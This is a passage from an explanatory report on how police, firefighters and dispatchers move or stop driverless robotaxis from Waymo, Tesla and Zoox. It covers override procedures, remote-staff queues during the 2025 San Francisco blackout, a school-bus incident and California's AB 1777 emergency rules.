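To get authorisation, the official then gives a name and agency and asks for manual mode. On the phone line, the official also gives the car's licence plate or location. Staff may ask for proof of identity, which irritated Banda but keeps impostors out. The check need not take long. In Dallas the assistant spent more than 30 seconds on the fault before he asked for the badge number. He could have asked for it at the start and checked it while he waited for the system.

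Waymo's staff disengage the software by switching the car to manual mode. Until they do, the gear selector, the parking brake and the off switch don't respond. The official can confirm the change by trying to shift gear. This step takes longer if the official doesn't know the car, and a flat 12-volt battery can prevent it because the car then cannot shift out of Park. A failed connection to Waymo would presumably prevent it too. In that case, Waymo's guidance allows officials to move the car by any "appropriate means", but warns that this will probably damage the car's sensors.

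Once the car is in manual mode, the official drives it like any other and only has to find somewhere to leave it. The Austin officer had a parking garage nearby. The officer on Interstate 280 had to drive to an exit. Any officer who drives a car away like this leaves a patrol car and other duties behind.

The guide has no separate step for handing the car back after an official has driven it. It does cover confirming with police that a car may drive itself again after a traffic stop, and towing, which requires a flatbed truck. In the Interstate 280 case, a tow truck collected the car. A slow handover matters little to the emergency response if the car is in a parking lot, but it matters more if the car is at the kerb outside a fire.

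All this is easy enough for someone who has practised it. Police in Culver City, near Los Angeles, condensed the request for manual mode into a few lines of a training bulletin, reusing much of Waymo's wording (Culver City Police Department, 2024). Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers from over 150 agencies in person, and it launched a free online course with the GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices. But a Waymo may stop in front of any officer, trained or not. In March, city spokespeople told the Texas Tribune that Dallas was still working out its protocols, and a city protocol might not have reached Banda anyway, because he worked for the county. On 28 May, the day of the explosion, Texas began to require companies to obtain state authorisation and to file a plan for how emergency officials should deal with their cars. Filing a plan does not train deputy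 constables like Banda, and a large label by the driver's door with three instructions on it might have helped him more.

### Free roadside assistance

Five Austin council members wrote to Waymo that it was "unacceptable" for emergency staff to have to turn their attention to moving its car during an active response. The head of San Francisco's emergency department had made much the same complaint about the demands on her city's police and firefighters. Local News Matters points out that there is no easy way to add up what this help has cost.

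Each takeover costs very little. If an officer's time is worth $120 an hour, an invented figure, the three and a half minutes in Dallas cost $7. The greater loss is the work the officer would otherwise have been doing, which could matter a great deal near a shooting or a burning building. The public bears that loss, while the company keeps the savings from not employing a driver. Waymo compares poorly with other motorists here. Police do help people whose cars have broken down, but a human driver whose car works will normally move it when an officer shouts.

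Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns for safer transport, replied in the Texas Tribune that Austin already had a system that let an officer get in and move the car, which had not existed four years earlier. A San Francisco fire in February 2023 supports his point. A police officer who wanted to keep a Waymo off the hoses lit a flare, shouted at the car to stay and asked his dispatcher to find someone who could disable it. Cole (2023) recounts in *‘You Stay!’* that the car then sat in the junction while remote staff disabled it.

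The reply shows why the override should exist, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who bears the cost. Without the override, officers would still have to deal with the car and would wait longer for it to move. No company crew could have reached Nueces Street in 90 seconds, but the company could fairly be expected to pay for the officers' help and to make it rarely necessary. A fixed charge for each takeover, well above $7, would give it a reason to do both. A charge on takeovers alone would also give companies a reason to discourage them, so it should apply to any blockage that needed an official's help, including one resolved by a phone call. Austin can't impose such a charge under Texas law. The city has asked the state to let officers ticket the cars more quickly, which might have a similar effect.

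Blockages have continued. On 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo got into a standoff with an Austin fire engine trying to turn into a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*.

### The passenger, and who is responsible

Unlike the cars in Dallas and on Nueces Street, the one on Interstate 280 had a passenger. The passenger could not have driven it out, because the controls don't respond until Waymo releases them. Waymo has told riders whose trip goes wrong to stay in the car with the seat belt fastened and contact support, and its help pages have also promised that a roadside team will arrive within a few minutes and drive them on. That advice is reasonable on a city street, but on a freeway closed by fire, the roadside team would have had to get past the closure, and a passenger who got out would have had to walk along a road where cars were reversing.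 The officer was the passenger's best way out. He was also a stranger who got into the front seat and drove the wrong way up a freeway, so it would be sensible for the procedure to include a brief explanation, from the officer or through the car's speakers.

Texas's 2017 law on automated vehicles made the owner of the driving software the car's operator, for the purposes of traffic law, while the software is engaged. Once Waymo's staff disengage the software, the person at the wheel is fairly clearly the driver, as in any other car. The highway patrol seems to have taken a similar view of the Interstate 280 incident, when its spokesperson stressed that the Waymo "was never in autonomous mode while driving wrong way".

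Liability for an accident is less clear. Waymo's guide does not cover who pays if an officer in manual mode hits someone or injures the passenger. In the United States, such a claim would normally go to the officer's employer, which may have some legal immunity for its officers' actions in an emergency. The passenger could argue that Waymo should share the blame, since the officer was driving only because its car could not. Waymo could respond that the officer made the mistake. But if the brakes had failed, Waymo could not use the officer's driving as an excuse, because it owned and maintained the car.

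A simple rule would make the company cover any damage during a takeover that its staff have authorised, unless the officer was reckless. The passenger would then have one party to claim against, and officers would have less reason to hesitate before getting in.

An accident would be hardest to judge if it happened in the seconds around the handover, for example if the car lurched as the software disengaged. The judgment would depend on the car's record of when manual mode began. Waymo holds that record and, in its guide, tells police to send a warrant, subpoena or similar legal request if they want the car's data.

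## Cars without a steering wheel: Tesla Cybercab and Zoox

The officers in Austin, Dallas and Woodside could drive the Waymos away because those cars had steering wheels and pedals. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi have neither. Tesla opened the Cybercab to passengers in parts of Austin on 3 September 2026, so the city's firefighters had to learn another way to clear a car off the road.

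### Moving a Cybercab

An official can hold a Cybercab still without Tesla's permission. Under Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), the official should first ask Tesla staff to immobilise the car, either on a 24-hour phone line for emergency workers or through the speaker in the pillar behind the door. The official then surrounds the car with obstacles its cameras can see, which Tesla calls caging, chocks the wheels and props a door open. The software should park the car when a door opens. If nobody answers, the official should cage the car before touching it.

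Tesla wants officials to wait until its staff confirm that the software is off. The hazard lights are an unreliable sign of this. They flash at about twice the normal rate when the software has disengaged, according to the company documents quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*, but they also flash rapidly when the car has a fault or a bad connection and is still looking for somewhere to pull over.

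Tesla's staff may be able to move a Cybercab remotely, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*. Otherwise, an official needs to use the car's own controls. The official must be in uniform and hold a badge or other official identification up to the camera on the pillar. A Tesla representative then verifies the official's identity and unlocks the controls, according to Tesla's interaction plan, quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*.

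The Cybercab's controls are a joystick on the touchscreen, with buttons beside it to stop the car and sound the horn. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reports that two riders saw the joystick appear by accident and could not move the car with it. Their failed attempt suggests that the screen alone doesn't let anyone control the car.

The other method is to push the car. It has to be in Neutral, since pushing it in any other state can overheat the motor and risk electric shock. It also needs power from its low-voltage battery, which runs the screen, locks and lights. The parking brake comes on if that power fails or if the car rolls faster than 5 mph (8 km/h). A Cybercab that can't shift into Neutral needs a tow truck that lifts all four wheels.

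Tesla intends these methods only for moving the car "a very short distance". That would be enough for a car blocking a fire station, but it would not have been enough on Interstate 280, where the officer drove a Waymo back to an exit. If the joystick has a speed limit like the one for pushing, moving the car a mile would take 12 minutes.

### What Austin's firefighters object to

Tesla let Austin's firefighters practise on the Cybercab before it entered service, but not all of them were reassured. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* lists the worries that Captain Matthew McElearney described to NBC News, which were about using the touchscreen with gloves or with sweaty, dirty hands, and about a cracked screen or a car with no power. Wilkins (2026), in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*, adds that McElearney found the controls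 limited in speed and thought they needed "maybe some finesse". He did not want somebody inching the car along with their fingertips when "it zigs when it's supposed to zag". Neither article quotes a reply from Tesla.

Loss of power is the hardest of these to work around. Tesla warns that the touchscreen may not work after a collision, and it advises against reconnecting low-voltage power then because of the fire risk. Crews who cut the low-voltage supply to make the car safe to work on may also lose the screen, and they lose the speakers they were using to talk to Tesla. They would have to move the car before cutting the supply, which may be impossible with someone trapped inside.

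A steering wheel would not solve this, because a Waymo with a flat battery is stuck too. The cars that blocked Nueces Street and the street in Dallas had power and had not crashed. In cases like those, a wheel helps because any officer already knows how to use it and can drive at an ordinary speed to wherever there is room. So the complaint about finesse may matter more often than the one about power.

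Andre Jordan, a division chief in the department, is less worried. He said driverless cars were unlikely to be a particular public safety concern because there were relatively few of them and the companies were paying a lot of attention, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*. The first reason will weaken as the fleets grow.

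Jalopnik wrote that nobody had reported a Cybercab obstructing an emergency by 15 September, and FOX 7 Austin mentioned no such case on 30 September. This is weak evidence, because it covers less than four weeks of a small service and Austin had been logging only about ten complaints a month across all companies.

### Zoox

Zoox has trained emergency workers too, including 20 in Las Vegas. The answers they got were less complete than Tesla's instructions, judging by Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*, which summarises a Washington Post report. The vehicle weighs nearly 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg), and if it blocks a road, pulling it is better than pushing it. If it loses its connection, it should pull over by itself. Emergency workers could not yet shut it off by hand, though Zoox was working on that.

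Pulling over is a reasonable response to a lost connection, but it may leave the vehicle somewhere a fire crew needs. Without a connection, Zoox's remote staff presumably couldn't help, so the crew would have to find something strong enough to pull the vehicle.

In its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), Zoox gives emergency workers a phone number and asks them to treat anyone inside the car as a rider, not as a contact for the company. This matters at a crash, where emergency workers would naturally ask the person in the car what happened and tell them to move it.

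### Checking who is asking

Companies mostly don't check identity before letting someone stop a car. Anyone can open the door of a Waymo or a Cybercab. Kodiak, which makes driverless truck software, provides a switch that immobilises the truck, in a labelled box on the driver's side of the cab. The risk seems acceptable because a needless stop usually delays the vehicle by only a few minutes. Letting someone move a car is riskier because it gives a stranger control of a heavy machine that may have a passenger in it.

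Companies have at least four ways to check that the person asking has authority. Tesla uses a camera for the Cybercab. Waymo and Kodiak ask callers for details such as a name and agency. A company could also give officials a code, or a physical key like the ones that many American fire departments carry for lockboxes on buildings.

| Check | Delay | Protection against an impostor | When it fails a real official |
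|---|---|---|---|
| Badge and uniform shown to a camera | Seconds, once a member of staff is watching | Moderate, since staff can judge only what they see | Smoke, darkness, plain clothes, no connection |
| Call to a known line | Perhaps half a minute to give the details, plus any wait | Moderate, or strong if staff confirm with the official's dispatcher | Noise, no signal, busy staff |
| Code issued by the company | Seconds, if the official has it to hand | Strong for a personal code, weak for one that thousands share | The official never got one or has forgotten it |
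| Physical key | Almost none | Depends on how well departments keep track of keys | The official isn't carrying it |

The delays are rough judgments, since nobody has published timings for most of these checks. A key could work without a network or remote staff, which is a large advantage. But it probably would not have helped Jonathan Banda in Dallas, who is unlikely to have had the right one. Someone at the scene may not have the right code either. A code shared by all the emergency workers Waymo has trained would not stay secret for long, and personal codes would give each worker one more thing to remember for every company.

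A dispatcher may be best placed to confirm an official's identity, because dispatchers know which crews they have sent to an address and a company can verify the dispatch centre's line in advance. The official would radio a request, and the dispatcher would confirm it to the company. This also takes time, but it can happen while the official walks to the car. It wouldn't help an officer who came across the incident by chance and had not yet reported it.

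The strictness of the check should also depend on what the person could do with the car. One of McElearney's complaints was that the Cybercab's controls move it slowly, but the low speed limits the harm an impostor could do. If Tesla released an empty car at once and finished checking within 30 seconds, an impostor driving at 5 mph would get about 67 metres before staff could take back control. That risk seems acceptable if it saves a real firefighter half a minute. It would be unfair to a passenger, so a company should finish the check first when somebody is inside, unless the car is in obvious danger. An order that moves many cars needs a much stronger check than one that moves a single car. Identity checks also can't stop a real officer from misusing the power.

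### One procedure for every maker

Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, wants "one standard approach across the board". He says in the Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* that a firefighter on a four-minute response has no time to work out which company's car is in the way and look up how to handle it.

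The number of procedures supports his point. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies in February, some of them for trucks. If each were 38 pages long, like Tesla's Cybercab guide, a firefighter would have nearly 700 pages to learn.

The procedures also differ between companies. Pushing is an approved method for a Cybercab in Neutral, but Zoox recommends pulling. An official reaches Waymo by scanning a code on the front side window, and Tesla by speaking at the pillar behind the door. A crew can't open the hood of a dead Cybercab with an ordinary 12-volt jump starter, because the car needs a 48-volt supply. Tesla built some Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals for testing, so a crew that recognises the model still can't be sure which controls it has.

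As a step towards a common approach, researchers led by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute developed two guides for *Identification of Needs and Strategies for First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, one to recognising automated vehicles and one to dealing with them. Such guides help firefighters learn how the cars differ, but a standard would remove some of those differences.

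A full standard may not be possible while the vehicles have such different machinery, and one written too early could lock in a clumsy method. But the steps before anyone moves the car don't depend on the machinery. Companies could share a single phone number and route calls by licence plate, put the same label in the same place, and accept the same proof of identity. That would deal with most of the problems Dwiggins describes, since a firefighter would no longer need to know which company's car it was.

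### The federal position

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government checks afterwards. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's certification of the Cybercab on 4 September 2026, one day after the launch (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). The agency is examining the technical data and processes that Tesla used (Axios, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*). Jalopnik lists the lack of hand controls and of rear visibility among the alleged failures to meet the standards.

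Zoox had a similar dispute with the agency. To settle an earlier inquiry into its vehicles, Zoox asked for an exemption to offer rides to invited passengers in a demonstration programme, and it expected to keep its vehicles on the road in the meantime. Zoox has since received an exemption, but Tesla had not received one by mid-September.

The administration wants fewer regulatory barriers to driverless cars, and regulators are rewriting the old rules, so the investigation doesn't mean that the government wants steering wheels back. Axios describes the disagreement with Tesla as one about speed. But a car without a steering wheel may be harder to move out of the way, so the new rules could undermine the agency's July call to the industry.

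McElearney wants federal regulators to require a steering wheel. A state might struggle to do so itself. When California considered a bill to require a manual override, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that federal law might pre-empt parts of it. A steering wheel requirement would be simple to impose and inspect, but it would mean redesigning or withdrawing the Cybercab and Zoox's vehicle.

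Federal regulators could instead require a result and let the companies choose the controls. For example, they could require that an officer with no special training be able to move the car 50 metres within two minutes of reaching it, even if its low-voltage battery is flat. The Austin officer on Nueces Street met the time and distance requirement in a Waymo, but a Waymo with a flat battery would fail the battery requirement. A joystick might meet the time limit, and regulators could test this by giving one to officers who have never seen it.

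## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: too few remote staff

An official who wants to drive a Waymo or a Cybercab out of the way needs someone at the company to release the controls. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and for several hours Waymo had too few people to respond to both its cars and the city's emergency dispatchers.

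Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The company's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers moved two others, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops, a figure that some accounts give as the number of stranded cars. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars had driven in the area, so they averaged almost two long stops each. The company had declined to give a figure at a hearing three weeks earlier. It says the count of stops includes some ordinary waits in traffic. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objects that the count leaves out shorter stops, which can also jam a junction when the traffic lights are out.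 Both points are fair, so the count is only a rough measure of the disruption.

### The evening of 20 December

The city's transport agency, SFMTA, compiled records from the police, fire and emergency departments. The times below come from its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and from Waymo's filing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail |
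| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic; firefighters move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for remote help rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th streets; a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown, and the city tells the companies to avoid the area |
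| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking Grant Avenue, near the fire |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of cars in the way |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say whether the delay harmed the patient. The car at the substation got in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote staff probably wasn't the cause.

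Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and the 53-minute call made up a third of it. The 31 calls were a small part of the dispatchers' work that day, as they also took 3,978 emergency calls, compared with an average of 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself. The line had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

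The CPUC also asked whether the stopped cars had passengers. Waymo replied only with its usual advice to riders and a note that they may leave the car if they choose. According to a letter from CPUC (2026), its staff later asked for more information, and in May Waymo supplied its procedures for keeping riders safe during operational disruptions.

### Why the cars asked all at once

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then cross in turn. Sometimes the software asks a remote assistant to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the outage also caused "a concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. Waymo introduced the check during its early deployment and says it worked in smaller outages.

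The check makes sense on a normal day because a light that looks dead may be working but hard to see, and crossing on red is dangerous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one signal in 1,000 is out and the software mistakes a working signal for a dead one once in 10,000 times. About one in 11 of the signals that looked dead would then be working, so it would be worth asking a person. If a blackout had put out nine signals in ten, only about one in 90,000 of the signals that looked dead would be working. The check therefore had almost no value during the blackout, when the cars used it most.

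Since the blackout, Waymo has made it possible for its staff to mark a region as being without power. This gives the cars information they needed during the blackout and reduces the number of requests they send. An alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. With this tool, Waymo could have marked the area by 3 p.m., when its own buildings had lost power.

The drawback of the change is that the cars now make more decisions without remote staff. The Taxi Workers Alliance passed on internet comments saying that some Waymos had driven through dark junctions without stopping. This is weak evidence, but a car that requests help less often could make this mistake. Knowing about a power cut also helps only with traffic lights. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble or broken pavement, and the answers would differ from street to street.

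### How a queue of cars grows

A company can share a few remote staff among many cars because most cars need no help at any given moment. Call centres share staff among callers in the same way, and often use the Erlang C formula to estimate how many they need. The transport researcher Noah Goodall uses the formula in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a paper on citywide lockdowns.

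The formula gives the share of requests that must wait because everyone is busy. It needs two numbers. N is the number of staff on duty. A is the load, which is the number of requests arriving per minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each one takes. Then:

Share that must wait = W / (S + W)

S = 1 + A + A<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + A<sup>N−1</sup>/(N−1)!

W = (A<sup>N</sup>/N!) × N/(N − A)

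N! means N × (N−1) × … × 1. S covers the cases where at least one person is free, and W covers the cases where all N are busy. The formula applies only when A is smaller than N.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty in early 2026. The following table uses assumed request loads, because the company has not published how many requests its cars made that evening or how long each took. The waiting times also assume that each request takes an assistant one minute.

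| Load (A), with 70 staff | Share of requests that wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 60 | about 15% | 6 seconds |
| 65 | about 44% | 12 seconds |
| 69 | about 86% | 1 minute |
| 70 or more | eventually all | the queue grows without limit |

If the load rises 30%, from 50 to 65, about 90 times as many requests have to wait, but the waits are still short. A wait of several minutes suggests that the load was very close to 70 or above it, or that each request took much longer than a minute. At a load of 80, the backlog would grow by ten requests a minute and reach 550 in the 55 minutes between the start of the surge and the suspension of service.

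The backlog in a real queue cannot exceed the number of cars on the road, because each car stops while it waits for an answer and so doesn't send a second question from the next junction.

Seventy remote staff can supply 4,200 minutes of help in an hour. If all 829 cars had been out at the same time, about five minutes of help per car in that hour would have used up all of it, leaving nobody for Waymo's cars in other cities.

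Sharing staff is still efficient on an ordinary day. If Waymo split the 70 staff into ten separate teams of seven and divided a load of 50 equally among them, about 32% of requests would wait instead of 0.5%, because idle staff on one team could not help a busy team. The advantage of sharing depends on cars needing help at different times, but in a blackout they need it all at once. Erlang C also assumes that requests arrive independently, so actual waits in a sudden surge would be worse than those in the table.

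The order in which staff answer the cars' requests for help also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first. A photograph from that day shows at least ten Waymos lined up on one street. If the front car was last in the queue for help, the cars behind it would have stayed stuck even after staff answered them.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets either, since the cars still had to reach a depot or a parking space. Many would have had to cross more dark junctions on the way, which may be why the city's reports peaked after 6 p.m. Waymo could have stopped sending cars into the affected area at 3 p.m., when the queue was still short. Keeping new trips out of part of one city would have cost little, though Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at that stage, and a company can't shut down for every power cut.

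### A separate line for emergency calls

Dispatchers who called a dedicated number still had to wait. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed answers on that line (SFCTA, 2026). In effect, a call about a blocked ambulance was competing with routine requests about traffic lights.

Waymo could have prevented this with very few people. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about six an hour. If each had needed five minutes of work, they would have taken up about half of one person's time. With three staff reserved for emergency calls, fewer than 2% of callers would have had to wait. The calls probably came in clusters, so it might have taken four or five people. Some of the calls, though, were repeats about a car that Waymo hadn't yet moved.

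Even a prompt answer may not be enough. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in the San Francisco Fire Department, told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move the car. Waymo apologised at the hearing and said it had given its hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It would not say when it would have more capacity.

### How many cars one person can supervise

Published estimates of how many vehicles one remote worker can handle vary widely. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a research review, mentions business plans in which one person supervises more than 30 vehicles. *Beyond safety drivers* calculates that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. Much of the difference comes from whether the person must watch the cars constantly or only respond when one requests help.

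In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University, in England, studied monitoring separately from problem-solving. They had 24 people act as remote monitors, each watching three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in separate 15-minute trials. Each car was a video of a drive around Coventry with occasional stops, which lasted about 20 seconds on average (Bogg and Birrell, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, 2026). Roughly once every ten minutes, each car also made a longer stop designed to tempt the participant to step in, for instance by requesting help or staying still after the light had turned green. Participants only had to decide whether to pass the car to a separate operator.

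They were most aware of the situation when watching five cars, and they monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking ordinary stops for trouble and handing over cars that needed no help. The longer a car stood still, the more likely they were to step in, and more than half of the needless handovers came while passengers were getting in or out. Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to a bias towards acting.

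The result for nine cars is less clear. The 2025 paper concludes that people could manage nine for a short time without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably". With only 24 participants, a real decline might not have reached statistical significance. If so, nine cars would be risky as a normal workload.

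The experiment is weak evidence of how many people Waymo needs to answer its cars. The participants had little experience of monitoring, the trials were short, and nobody had to fix anything. Waymo's assistants also mostly respond to requests. But a person who only responds cannot catch a problem that the car has failed to detect. The first concern in Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* is that the software has to recognize when it needs help. Cruise's software failed to do so when its car dragged the pedestrian. If regulators want people to catch such mistakes, somebody has to watch the cars, and five to seven cars per person is a reasonable starting point.

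### The dispute over a fixed ratio

SB 1246, the California bill that would require a manual override, would also require at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five robotaxis at all times. Waymo has about one for every 43 of its cars, though not all of them are on the road at once. A fleet of 3,000 working cars would need 600 people on duty under the bill.

SEIU, a large service workers' union, sponsors the bill and argues that the blackout proved the companies' staffing inadequate. The industry's trade group, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, replies that lawmakers should not set a ratio in law and should first see how California's new 30-second limit for answering emergency officials' calls works. Both sides have money at stake. SEIU's local branches have also asked the CPUC to consider what driverless cars will do to human drivers' jobs, and every extra assistant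 costs the companies part of what they save on drivers. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation cited Bogg and Birrell in its analysis of the ratio, but their experiment is weak support for it if the assistants only answer questions.

One assistant for every five cars would have helped in the blackout. If every car had requested help at once and each answer had taken a minute, the last answer would have come after five minutes. Seventy people would have needed about 12 minutes to answer 829 cars. On most days, though, the larger staff would have very little to do. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, a person responsible for five cars would be busy for only five minutes an hour.

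The industry's answer is also incomplete, because the 30-second limit does not apply to requests from cars. A company could meet the limit with a few reserved staff and still leave hundreds of cars waiting at junctions.

Regulators could instead set a time limit for answering the cars' requests for help, for example by requiring a company to answer 95% of them within 30 seconds. The company would have to show in a drill that it could do this with every traffic light in its service area out. It could meet the limit by hiring more people, keeping some on call or building cars that ask less often. SFMTA has asked for something similar, with emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. Missy Cummings of George Mason University also wants remote operations to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness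 During Crises* (2025).

A time limit would tempt companies to make their cars ask for help too rarely, so regulators would also have to count the mistakes that cars make without asking. They would need to know how many requests the cars send and how long the cars wait for an answer. Waymo left both figures out of its filing. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the March hearing that the company can increase its remote staff to match demand. It evidently did not add staff fast enough on 20 December, and his colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many people it had added since.

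### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

Adding remote staff shortens the queue but doesn't ensure that each answer is right. On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The road has two lanes in each direction and no divider, so Texas law requires traffic on both sides to stop. A Waymo coming the other way stopped. School Bus Fleet reports that after several other vehicles had illegally passed the bus, the car sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

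These findings from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates crashes, are preliminary, and the investigation is still open. Six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The car did no worse than the other drivers, and it had acted correctly until it requested help.

Waymo had already recalled its software in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Investigators have since added a case from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The remote assistant's mistake explains one of these incidents but not necessarily the others.

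The assistant was in Novi, Michigan. SB 1246, partly a response to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines, would require remote staff to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. The location requirement would not have prevented this mistake, and the licence requirement probably would not have either. The day was clear and the road was dry, so bad weather does not excuse the mistake.

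It is hard to assign responsibility to either the software or the remote worker. According to Koopman, the industry holds that the computer is driving, and is responsible for safety, if the remote worker has no steering wheel. On that view, Waymo's software broke the law, even though a person had given it the wrong information. Waymo is answerable either way, because it runs the software and arranges the remote help.

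A mistaken "Yes" would have kept the car waiting for perhaps a minute, but a mistaken "No" could have killed a child, so one "No" should not be enough to release a car that has already stopped for a bus. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree. If each were wrong once in 100 times (an invented rate) and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. In practice, both would be wrong somewhat more often because they would be looking at the same pictures. A second opinion also doubles the work. Waymo probably has enough staff to do this for school buses, but if it did the same for every dark traffic light in a blackout, a load of 35 would become 70, and its staff would never catch up.

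## California's emergency rules: phone line, override and area orders

Police officers and dispatchers in Austin, Dallas and San Francisco depended on whatever help the company was ready to give. Those in California now have a legal right to some of that help. After the San Francisco obstructions of 2023, the state legislature passed AB 1777, which added section 38751 to the Vehicle Code, effective 1 July 2026. The section applies only to cars with no human operator inside. It binds the "manufacturer", which in practice means the company that holds the permit to run the cars.

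### Who may give an order

Under the section, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), "emergency response officials" include emergency dispatchers, first responders and peace officers, a legal category covering city police, sheriffs' deputies and the Highway Patrol. The list is open-ended, so others may qualify. An emergency must be sudden and unexpected and demand immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A warehouse fire clearly meets this definition, but a fireworks show that the city has planned for months does not, unless something goes wrong.

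### Thirty seconds to answer

The company must keep a phone line for these officials, free to public agencies, whenever one of its driverless cars is on a public road. A person must answer within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness" of all the company's cars on public roads. For a fleet of thousands, that can only mean a live map and the status of each car. Every car must also have a two-way voice device that lets an official beside it reach a person within 30 seconds.

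Waymo would have far exceeded the limit during the San Francisco blackout, when a dispatcher waited 53 minutes. But the limit covers only the wait for an answer. In Dallas, Jonathan Banda needed about two more minutes after someone answered before he could drive the car away. The rules would give a California officer in his position no deadline for that step.

The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, allow the official to move it, or make it move as the official directs. On a strict reading, a company that could only immobilise its cars would comply, which wouldn't help when a stationary car is blocking an ambulance. The DMV's April 2026 regulations partly fix this. According to the California State Assembly's background paper, remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow emergency workers' instructions. If the car has an override,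 they must also be able to help emergency workers use it. But a remote assistant who only advises the software can't carry out an instruction that the software won't accept.

### Access to an override, if there is one

The section's override rule applies only to cars "equipped with an override system" that lets someone physically present move the vehicle, though people often describe it as requiring a manual override in every driverless car. The company must give police and firefighters access to that system in an emergency and train them to use it. Waymo's cars have such a system, and the joystick on the Cybercab's touchscreen would probably count as one. A car with no controls at all would still be legal under this section if the phone line and the voice link worked.

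The right of access also covers fewer people than the definition of an emergency official. It includes law enforcement and firefighters, but not paramedics as such. An ambulance crew facing a stopped Waymo can phone the company and ask it to move the car, but the section gives the crew no right to drive it. This omission seems odd, since the crew may have a patient who can't wait.

A commercial vehicle with a weight rating of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) needs no voice device, and its maker need not give police access to an override. The phone line and the area orders still apply. An officer who finds a driverless truck stopped across a freeway would therefore have to find the company's number and call it. The exemption matters more since April, when the new regulations opened California's roads to driverless heavy trucks. The DMV may write separate rules for them after consulting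 the Highway Patrol.

### Orders for an area

An official can send an emergency geofencing message by any commonly available method and can identify the area by a street address, an intersection or coordinates. The message must include an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the official can extend that duration. An official who wants to start sending messages notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the information needed to send them.

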